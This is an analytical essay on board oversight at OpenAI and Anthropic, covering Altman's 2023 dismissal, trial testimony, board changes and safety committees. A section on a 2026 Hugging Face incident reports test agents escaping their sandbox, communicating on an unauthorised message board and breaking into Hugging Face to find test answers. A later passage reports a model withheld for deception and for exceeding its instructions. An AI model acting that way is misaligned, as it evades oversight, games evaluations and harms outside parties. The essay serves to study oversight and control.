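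McCauley testified that one of the candidates Altman recommended was Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and that D'Angelo had interviewed him. She recalled that Taylor himself may have said he had known Altman for a long time and had many connections to him. She doubted that Taylor could make decisions about Altman impartially.

Altman also wanted Hurd to return to the board. According to Toner, he proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Hurd's campaign while still expecting him back. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told Altman this seemed very inappropriate, and he didn't make the donation. A director who had just received such a large gift from the chief executive would have found it awkward to vote against him, even if neither man had intended that.

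In April 2023 Altman suggested that D'Angelo should leave the board. D'Angelo's company, Quora, had a product called Poe that gave users access to AI models from OpenAI and its competitors, and Altman told the board that this conflict of interest had grown too large. Toner was surprised, because the directors had already agreed that a conflict would disqualify a director only if they were closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, which Quora was not doing. Brockman then gave another reason, that D'Angelo was confusing people inside OpenAI by being both a customer and a director. Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo first, but later learned that Altman had never tried to resolve the problem with him.

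Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse, because D'Angelo had become a more active director after he saw a demonstration of GPT-4 in the summer of 2022. But the complaint about Poe was plausible. Loeber, writing without access to this testimony, also thought Poe was too close to OpenAI's business and that D'Angelo should have resigned when he began working on it.

Nearly all of this account comes from Toner and McCauley, who voted to dismiss Altman and then lost their own seats. There was also a reasonable case for the candidates Altman preferred, because OpenAI had billions of dollars from Microsoft and one of the fastest-growing products in the world, while its board had little experience of running a large company. The board probably needed both kinds of director, and in principle the two sides could have agreed to appoint one of each.

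A self-perpetuating board makes such a bargain difficult, because each new director also votes on later appointments. OpenAI's board was split evenly between three directors who worked for the company (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three who did not (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner). If the two groups voted as blocs, whichever gained one more ally would control every future vacancy. The situation resembles the deadlock that Donaldson and colleagues modelled.

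The writer Gwern, quoted by Willison (2023), argued that Altman tried to remove Toner because, without her, his side would have had three votes out of five and could have appointed allies from then on. This is an interpretation of Altman's motives, and three directors could not remove Toner from a board of six, so Altman needed either a fourth vote or her resignation. McCauley testified that Altman had falsely claimed that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave. If he did make that claim, it would have helped him get the fourth vote. Sutskever also had doubts about Toner. In October 2023 she had published an article criticising OpenAI, which he remembered as praising Anthropic and thought close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. At one point he supported asking her to leave.

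### The case against Altman

Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In 2023 he took them to Toner. She testified that the directors acted because of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than any single event, according to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026).

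After several conversations, the three outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* gives his account of what followed. He wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another, and he sent it to the three directors in a disappearing email. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He believed the board should dismiss Altman. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

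The evidence in the memo was weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of the screenshots came from one person, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati. Sutskever also wrote that the startup investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He later testified that second-hand knowledge was useful as "an invitation for further investigation".

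One of the most serious claims has since gained better support. Sutskever wrote in the memo that Altman had misrepresented the view of Jason Kwon, another executive, on whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed a safety review. Sutskever had not asked Kwon about this. But Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip OpenAI's internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

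A lawyer asked McCauley about six matters, and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision:

- Altman's delay over adding an AI safety expert to the board
- his claim that the safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4
- a test of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's review, which he had not disclosed
- his failure to tell the directors before OpenAI released ChatGPT
- his claim about what McCauley had said of Toner
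- his claim that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review

Four of these concern what the board or its safety reviewers knew about products, and the other two concern who would sit on the board. The directors were therefore objecting partly to how board members were chosen, because they thought Altman was shaping the board that was supposed to judge him.

### The dismissal

Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo dismissed Altman on a video call on Friday 17 November and removed him and Brockman from the board. *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) reports that Brockman was the board's chair and had not been on the call. He resigned from the company that day. Murati became interim chief executive.

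The board said in its announcement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The company then told employees that the dismissal was not about malfeasance or its financial, business, safety or security practices, and described a breakdown in communications. This statement made the directors' position harder to defend, because several of the matters on McCauley's list involved safety reviews. Employees had to decide whether to support the board without seeing its evidence.

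Investors were surprised too. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI but had no seat on the board. Fortune (2023) reported that by Sunday Microsoft was working with Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and other investors to bring Altman back and replace the directors, and that Murati, Kwon and Lightcap were also pressing the board to resign. Altman was open to returning if the existing board left. The directors agreed in principle to step down and began vetting possible successors, but at first refused to go.

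Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and Brockman, and discussed taking most of OpenAI's staff. In texts with Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their OpenAI shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's. Microsoft's offer let employees threaten to leave without risking their careers. By Monday hundreds had signed a letter asking the board to resign. A Futurism headline put the number at 700.

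Sutskever signed as well, and testified that he changed sides because he thought the company would be destroyed. He recalled a meeting at which executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he didn't think these were extreme enough.

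The other directors still had a legal majority after Sutskever changed his mind. With Altman and Brockman gone, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held three of the board's four seats. They could have stayed on and appointed anyone they liked. But the staff might have gone to Microsoft, leaving the board in charge of a company without most of its employees.

Altman returned later that week under an agreement that replaced some directors, including Toner and McCauley. He testified that he came back at the board's invitation. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, pressed him about his conditions, which included removing the old directors and vetting new ones with Nadella's approval, according to California Insider.

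### What witnesses said under oath

Toner testified mostly about what the board was told. She learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed. Robertson, Lopatto and Field record in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that she took this as a sign that Altman didn't want to help the board oversee him. The directors also found out late that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund. According to Toner, he sat on the board as a supposedly independent director, meaning one without a financial interest in OpenAI, although a company's chief executive isn't usually called independent.

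McCauley said that Altman's behaviour had caused repeated crises and that the board doubted whether it could trust what he told it. She said employees had begun to copy his dishonesty. She worried that the nonprofit board was losing control of the for-profit company just as the risks from its technology were growing.

Zilis supported part of this story. She testified that the whole board had "voiced extreme concern" after OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling them. She had also questioned a possible deal with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. Her testimony should be treated with some caution because she has children with Musk, his lawyers represented her, and some of her answers in court differed slightly from her deposition. But she had also sent Altman a kind message after his dismissal, so she was not uniformly hostile to him.

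Murati, who had supplied most of Sutskever's evidence, is perhaps the most useful witness because her account does not fully support either side. She said that Altman told different people opposite things and undermined her in her job. Yet she wanted him to remain chief executive, and she asked the directors for a fuller justification of their decision, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She thought the board's process had been neither trustworthy nor transparent.

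Altman said he believed he was honest and trustworthy. He denied trying to deceive the board and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings. When Molo put the former directors' accusations to him, he mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he was not aware of it. Asked whether he had always told the truth, Altman said he was sure there had been times in his life when he had not, according to KIOS.

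*Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that on 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors decided that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Because the case was decided on timing, the verdict neither confirmed nor rejected what the former directors said about Altman.

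### Did the board act badly?

People who disagree about whether Altman deserved to be fired often say that the directors handled it poorly. The governance experts MacLellan interviewed criticised them for acting without the chair, giving investors no warning and announcing the news on a Friday afternoon. Laurie Yoler, who has sat on more than 25 boards, said that companies do better with larger boards and more varied experience. Another expert, Jo-Ellen Pozner, thought that the directors may have made the right decision but undermined their own aims by carrying it out badly.

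Sutskever later agreed with much of this. He testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". His memo had suggested that the directors talk to other people, including Bob McGrew, a senior colleague. More first-hand accounts would have given the directors a better case to present to employees. They could also have made sure before the vote that their interim chief executive supported the decision.

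The directors' defenders can answer some of these criticisms. Brockman was an ally of Altman's and the subject of the second memo, so telling him would probably have meant telling Altman. Microsoft had a large financial interest in keeping Altman and might have prevented the dismissal if it had been told. If Sutskever was right that Altman could make the discussions disappear, the directors were able to vote only because they kept those discussions secret, even though the secrecy looked amateurish.

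David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, supported the directors' view of their job. He said that a nonprofit board may dismiss a chief executive who does not advance the mission. He said the board should not tolerate incomplete or unreliable information from the chief executive, or a model release that skipped a safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinions assumed that Musk's side could prove its version of the facts. They also concerned whether a board has grounds to act, not how well it acts.

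A more careful board might still have lost. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power. Its employees held shares worth billions of dollars, and many may also have sincerely believed that Altman was the right leader. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an account by the journalist Keach Hagey, the directors failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. Better evidence might have convinced some of them, or at least split the executives. But it would not have changed Microsoft's interests, and it's unclear whether enough employees would have turned down an offer to follow Altman to Microsoft.

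### What made it possible to object

The board's recruitment history helps to explain why it confronted Altman at all. Of the four directors who dismissed him, only Toner had joined after he became chief executive in 2019, so only she counted as co-opted. That made one co-opted director on a board of six, far below the average share that Coles and colleagues found at large American companies. Two of the three directors who left in 2023, Hurd and probably Zilis, had also joined under Altman, so the departures left longer-serving members in the majority.

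This measure can mislead at OpenAI, however, because Altman had been on the board since the beginning and could vote on every later director, including D'Angelo and McCauley. A better explanation may be that no one person had chosen the directors. Sutskever was a co-founder, Toner probably came through a funder whose seat had nothing to do with Altman, and D'Angelo ran his own company. None of them obviously needed Altman's goodwill to get another board seat, though Sutskever worked for him and had about $4 billion in OpenAI shares.

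Toner and McCauley also knew each other from outside the board, as both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation funded largely by Open Philanthropy. Loeber objected that such a close link between two of the six directors made their votes predictable and less independent. He also saw a possible conflict of interest in Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic. That is a fair objection, but their acquaintance and shared concern about safety may also have made it easier for them to question Altman together.

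Individual directors were forceful at some times and agreeable at others. D'Angelo had served for about four years before the GPT-4 demonstration made him more active. Sutskever wrote the case for dismissal, voted for it and then signed a letter asking for it to be reversed. The directors had complained about ChatGPT's release a year before they dismissed Altman, and had let him handle D'Angelo's supposed conflict privately. In early 2023, the whole board might have seemed rather accommodating.

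Deadlock over appointments may have mattered as much as character. Altman's success should have given him the bargaining power over appointments that Hermalin and Weisbach describe. But he could not fill a seat without a vote from at least one of the outside directors, and they wanted people who knew about AI safety. This disagreement kept the board small. If the outside directors had accepted two of his candidates to keep the peace, four votes would no longer have been enough to dismiss him.

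The board mostly lacked the other parts of oversight capacity. It got information late, and the evidence it finally acted on came largely through two executives, Sutskever and Murati, who both later supported Altman's return. It had some expertise in AI but little in removing a chief executive. Nobody outside the board could legally overrule its vote to dismiss Altman, but the board had no money, staff or computing power to keep OpenAI running if the employees left.

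## OpenAI's board since November 2023

The agreement that brought Altman back as chief executive gave OpenAI a board of three. The new members were Bret Taylor, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Brockman also got his job back, but neither he nor Altman was on the board, and Altman accepted an outside investigation of the events behind his dismissal.

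### Choosing the new directors

Both sides could find something to like in this list. Taylor had been one of Altman's candidates for the old board. D'Angelo had voted to dismiss Altman and took part in the talks about his return. Keeping D'Angelo gave the new board a member who had received Sutskever's memo and could explain to the newcomers why the old board had acted. It is less clear who first suggested Summers.

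The sitting directors had the legal power to choose new directors. But Altman's conditions for returning included vetting the candidates with Nadella's approval, so Altman had a say in who would oversee him, as did Nadella, the head of OpenAI's largest investor.

Altman's position was understandable, because the old board had dismissed him without hearing his side and he wanted to know who would judge him next. Microsoft had billions of dollars at stake. But a candidate now had to be acceptable to the outgoing directors, Altman and Nadella, which made it hard for anyone with strong public views to be chosen. None of the four AI safety researchers whom the old board had considered that year got a seat. With only a few days to decide, the parties probably had little time to look beyond people they already knew.

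Microsoft also got a non-voting observer on the board. It gave up the observer seat in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining its ties to OpenAI.

### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023, Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. Its lawyers went through more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors and OpenAI executives.

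OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings on 8 March 2024. The law firm concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the board's decision to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without warning important stakeholders. The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman became a director again.

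The finding about Altman's conduct is weaker than it may sound, because very little that a chief executive does would oblige a board to dismiss him. Directors usually have to decide whether the organisation would be better off with someone else, and the summary doesn't address that question.

The statement about safety is also hard to reconcile with later testimony. McCauley agreed at the trial that Altman's claims about safety reviews had contributed to her decision. Both accounts could be true, because a director can believe that a product is safe and still lose trust in a chief executive who misreports whether anyone has checked it. But someone who read only the summary would not have learned that safety reviews were part of the dispute.

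Toner and McCauley complained in *The Economist* in May 2024 that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify the conclusion and had not made the investigation's report available to employees, the press or the public. Taylor and Summers rejected the former directors' claims in the same magazine, writing that in months of close contact they had found Altman highly forthcoming and collegial with his managers.

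Companies often keep such reviews confidential, partly so that witnesses will speak more freely and partly because a published report can help people who want to sue. WilmerHale also reached one conclusion unfavorable to Altman, that the old board had been entitled to dismiss him. But the lawyers worked for two directors who had joined under an agreement with Altman, and the company would have faced another crisis if they had advised removing him again. Publishing the evidence would have let outsiders judge whether these circumstances had affected the review's conclusions.

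### Who has joined and left

The new board added three directors on the day it published the summary, and it has grown in stages since. Until October 2025, everyone in the table sat on the nonprofit's board. The last column shows their positions after OpenAI reorganised into the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC.

| Director | Joined | Left | Background | Board since October 2025 |
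| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adam D'Angelo | April 2018 | | Chief executive, Quora | Both |
| Bret Taylor | November 2023 | | Former co-chief executive, Salesforce; co-founder of Sierra, an AI company | Both, as chair |
| Larry Summers | November 2023 | November 2025 | Economist; former Treasury secretary and Harvard president | Both, until he resigned |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | | Physician; former chief executive, Gates Foundation | Both |
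| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | | Lawyer; former general counsel, Sony | Both |
| Fidji Simo | March 2024 | 2025 | Chief executive of Instacart when she joined | Neither |
| Sam Altman | Returned March 2024 | | Chief executive, OpenAI | Both |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | | Retired general; former head of the National Security Agency | Both |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | | Professor of machine learning, Carnegie Mellon University | Foundation; observer at the company |
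| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | | Infrastructure investor | Both |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | | Founder and chief executive, Nubank | Both |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | | Chief executive, BNY | Both |
| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | | AI safety researcher and government adviser | Foundation; observer at the company |

Neither departure seems to have followed a dispute over oversight. Summers resigned after his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein were published. Simo left the board to become one of OpenAI's senior executives, and then announced a move to an adviser's role in July 2026, as UA.News' *OpenAI infrastructure chief Katti leaves role and will become adviser* mentions.

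With Christiano, the Foundation's board has eleven members, up from six in November 2023. Half the directors worked for OpenAI then, and only Altman does now. The old board had two people who built AI systems, Sutskever and Brockman, and an AI policy researcher, Toner, but nobody who had run a very large organisation. The current board has several people who have done so, as well as a lawyer and a former intelligence chief. Kolter and Christiano are its only members whose main work is AI research.

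The newest company directors have backgrounds in finance. According to the OpenAI Foundation, Vélez was a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia before he founded Nubank, a digital bank with more than 135 million customers, and Vince spent 26 years at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects their appointment with a possible stock market listing in 2027. A company preparing to list has good reason to want directors who understand accounts and investors. One of Vince's jobs at Goldman Sachs was chief risk officer, so a banking background does not imply that a director will go along with the chief executive or favour quick releases. Neither he nor Vélez has yet had to oppose Altman in public.

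OpenAI's board now looks much closer to its chief executive by the measure that Coles and colleagues used, which is the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. Nine of the eleven directors, or 82%, joined after Altman took the job in 2019. In November 2023, Toner was the only director who had. The figure doesn't show who recruited each director, and a board that replaces nearly all its members at once will score highly whoever chooses the new ones. In announcing the 2026 appointments, the Foundation described the new directors' experience but did not say who proposed them or whether Altman interviewed them.

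### How the Foundation controls the company

The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group PBC and can replace them at any time. When the reorganisation closed, the Foundation held 26% of the company's shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation's control therefore comes from voting rights that no other shareholder has.

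OpenAI put every Foundation director except Kolter on the company's board too, saying this would avoid "fragmented governance". The practical advantage is that directors on both boards see the company's plans and can ask its executives about them, while a wholly separate Foundation board would depend on what the company chose to share. The drawback is that the Foundation is supposed to replace company directors who neglect the mission, and nine of its eleven directors would be judging themselves.

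The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the reorganisation for nearly a year because OpenAI's assets belonged to a charity. They agreed not to oppose it on several conditions, two of which limit the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee may sit only on the Foundation's board, but may observe the company's meetings. Within a year, a second Foundation director also had to be off the company's board. Christiano's appointment gave the Foundation that second director about seven weeks before the deadline.

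Other conditions concern safety. The committee remains part of the Foundation's board and can require the company to reduce a risk or hold back a model, even one the company's own rules would let it release. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, which is to balance the two. Two outside officials can check OpenAI's conduct against this written rule, but only if they learn what the directors decided.

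Kolter and Christiano, the two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board, could matter in a close vote. Suppose four of the company's nine directors want to dismiss Altman and five, including Altman, do not. The four would lose on the company's board. But if Kolter and Christiano agreed with them, they would have six of the eleven votes at the Foundation, enough to replace the company directors who refused, as long as the bylaws require only a simple majority. If only three company directors wanted to dismiss Altman, the group would be one vote short of a majority at the Foundation.

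The Foundation also has a financial interest in the company's growth. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion, and the Foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A Foundation director who voted to delay a profitable model for a long time would be risking some of this wealth, which would pay for the Foundation's charitable work. Employees could also still threaten to leave, as they did in 2023.

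### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI formed its safety committee in May 2024, led by directors Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, the chief executive (OpenAI, 2024). Nakasone joined in June. The committee's first task was to spend 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety practices and then advise the full board. With Altman as a member, the committee was poorly placed to check his decisions. In September, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight body chaired by Kolter, and Altman left it.

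Descriptions of the committee's power vary. OpenAI (2025) told governments before an AI summit in Paris that the committee could delay a major release until the company had resolved its safety concerns. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the committee oversees the leadership's decisions. Сизов (2026) writes in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian account of a report by the news site TechCrunch, that the committee has the final say over releases.

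These descriptions are compatible if management decides first and the committee can then stop a release. In that case, the committee's practical power depends on what management shows it and how long before the launch. Directors who got the test results two days before a launch could still delay the model, but they would have to be very sure of their judgment.

Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a model's release until it had taken certain precautions. He would not say whether the committee had ever done so. Confidentiality may help the committee get candid answers from staff, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the committee has delayed several models or approved every one.

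### Paul Christiano's appointment

The old board had considered Christiano for a seat in 2023. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend, from 2017 to 2021. There he helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, worked on testing advanced models for the US government, and for a time was a trustee of the body that elects most of Anthropic's board.

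Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that the official was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he is a director of the Foundation and a member of the Safety and Security Committee, but only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano explains why he accepted the seat. He believes AI systems may soon be able to do AI research without people. OpenAI has predicted this could happen within 18 months, while his own guess ranges from several months to several years. Each improvement would then produce better automated researchers, which could make further improvements faster. He thinks the evidence is very uncertain, but that algorithms could improve more within six months of full automation than they have in the almost ten years since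 the invention of the transformer, the design behind current language models.

Christiano's second reason for concern is that developers use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to get as much reward as they can. He fears that this could motivate an agent to seek power, escape human control and hide what it has done, and he considers recent incidents evidence that the danger is more than theoretical. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but says these numbers express his own beliefs and don't come from a precise model.

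Christiano does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He describes his decision as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and says the other committee members take the problem seriously.

A new director rarely publishes such a gloomy assessment of the organisation's industry on the day he joins. The Foundation knew his views, and its announcement praised people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". The announcement about Vélez and Vince two months earlier had emphasised growth, technology and experience of leading large institutions. The board evidently wanted different things from different directors, which weakens the idea that it looks only for agreeable ones.

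Outsiders can also use Christiano's statement to judge him later. If the committee approves a model that he would once have considered too dangerous, they can ask what changed his mind, though they may not learn how he voted. His estimates show what he believes about AI, but not whether he would vote against colleagues he likes and respects.

A critic who joins the board could lose some freedom to speak. One commenter on the copy of Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* on the forum LessWrong argues that AI companies have captured much of the AI safety community, and interprets his association with OpenAI as a commitment not to discuss the companies honestly. The statement is some evidence against this, since it criticises the industry and names OpenAI. But directors have to keep confidences, and Christiano may find it hardest to speak about the problems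 he learns of as a director. Whether joining is worthwhile depends on what he can achieve on the board.

Christiano's vote on the committee could matter a good deal. The committee had four members in November 2025, so if nobody else has joined or left, he is one of five and needs two colleagues to agree with him for a majority. He can also attend the company's board meetings and hear its executives answer questions. But the two AI researchers overseeing OpenAI have no vote on the company's board, which approves its budget and largest deals and would normally decide whether to keep its chief executive. One advantage of being an observer is that Christiano has no duty to balance the interests of the company's shareholders against anyone else's.

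The Foundation added that, in his role as a senior technical adviser to the government, Christiano would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This protects the government's work from a conflict of interest but does not restrict what he may do for OpenAI. It also means that the government's testing centre loses his help in evaluating models from any company.

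### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to be in a closed environment, but they found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for answers to the test.

People inside OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that some agents had reached the internet. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July. The managers who dealt with it did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They repaired the system and let the tests resume, and the agents were communicating again by 8 July. OpenAI connected its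 models to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

If those managers lacked the information, the directors almost certainly did too. A more forceful board would not have helped unless someone had told it what the team had seen. Expertise on the board might have helped. OpenAI already had software that monitored the agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. A director who understood the monitoring could have asked in the spring which tests it left out.

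The committee's power over releases was also of little use, because the agents that did most of the damage ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The committee could have looked into internal testing, since it was responsible for safety practices across OpenAI, but without a planned launch, nobody had to submit the model for its review.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls and their effects. Three days later, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was conducting its review "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". On 28 July, OpenAI added that it would go over the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. So the committee received information and had a supervisory role, but none of these statements mentions anything it demanded, rejected or changed. OpenAI's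 account of the findings on 26 August does not mention the board or the committee.

OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who must escalate a warning, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most serious alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. No board committee could meet that fast, so directors have to rely on staff during an incident. The directors' job is to check beforehand that the rules are adequate and that staff who stop an expensive test won't suffer for it.

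### Pausing training and holding back a model

In the following weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's greater caution to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework.

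The framework may explain part of this, even if the directors took no action. It requires safeguards during development, not just before release, once a model reaches the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on Astra for this reason. If so, the company was following a rule it had adopted before anyone knew which model it would delay. Such rules can help an agreeable board, because directors find it easier to insist on an existing rule than to propose a pause themselves.

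OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model the company had placed at the Critical level and announced that its safeguards were good enough for release. Some of the supporting evidence was strong. In tests that tempted models to attack nearby systems instead of doing their assigned task, Astra never tried, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried 56% of the time. But the announcement attributes the pause, the restart and the release to "we" and doesn't mention the board or its committee. Under the rules OpenAI has described, the committee should at least have been able to stop the release. The company launched Astra days before Christiano joined.

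Later that month OpenAI again halted some training after further security problems. On 28 September, it confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done badly in alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

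Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems team, explained the decision to the press by saying the company had "an extremely high bar" for models it gives to users, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Neither that account nor Ray's attributes the decision to directors. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the choice but calls it "seemingly unilateral" and argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous model reaches the public.

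The public evidence indicates only that management announced these decisions and that the committee received briefings about some of the events behind them. It does not establish whether the committee ordered any of the pauses, approved Astra or had any part in shelving its successor. Christiano had been a member for less than three weeks when OpenAI shelved the model, and Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents by the time Christiano joined.

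The committee may have influenced releases despite this silence. Managers who expect it to refuse a release may withdraw the model before anyone votes, just as the chief executives in Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's study may have dropped proposals their boards disliked. A committee with real power could therefore go for years without using it. But management could also have held back GPT-6.1 Astra for its own reasons, such as fear of another public incident, and would then have done the same without a committee. Outsiders could distinguish the two explanations if management wanted to release a model that the committee thought unsafe, but OpenAI has not disclosed such a case.

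## Anthropic's board and the trust that elects most of it

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders used to work at OpenAI. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, wrote most of the document that commits OpenAI to developing AI safely, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. The founders gave the power to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors to outsiders, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. None of the trustees sits on Anthropic's board, whereas most directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the board of OpenAI's company.

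The trustees choose new trustees and also choose most of Anthropic's directors. The company has some influence over both choices.

### What the Trust can do

Anthropic said in 2023 that even the directors of a public benefit corporation have strong reasons to put shareholders first, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. But it also said that AI could greatly harm or benefit people who have no contract with the company and no way to bargain with it. Anthropic therefore created the Trust, a shareholder with no financial interest in the company's success. The Trust holds Class T shares, which carry no right to profits but let the trustees elect and remove certain directors.

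*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by the company's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the Trust as a "purpose trust", which pursues a stated aim instead of serving particular beneficiaries. The Trust's aim, like Anthropic's, is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Under the original plan, the trustees would elect one of five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that they would elect a majority within four years.

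The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to persuade their appointees on the board to do it, or replace those appointees with people who would. This takes longer than a board vote, but the trustees can remove a director they elected who becomes too close to the chief executive. No outsider has that power over a self-perpetuating nonprofit board.

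Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and did not expect them to intervene in everyday business. They could, for example, make sure that executives have reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to release them first. The company must also notify the trustees before it takes certain steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), gives the examples of handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring most of the company's shares. The trustees can't veto such steps, but the notice gives them time to act through the directors.

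The trustees need information to know when to act, and Morley and colleagues explain that they can ask the company for whatever is reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse, for instance, to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit. These exceptions are sensible, but in a dispute the managers would presumably be the first to decide whether one applied.

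### How the trustees got their seats

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees have elected their successors since then, so the Trust is self-perpetuating. The table lists the main position each trustee held when they joined.

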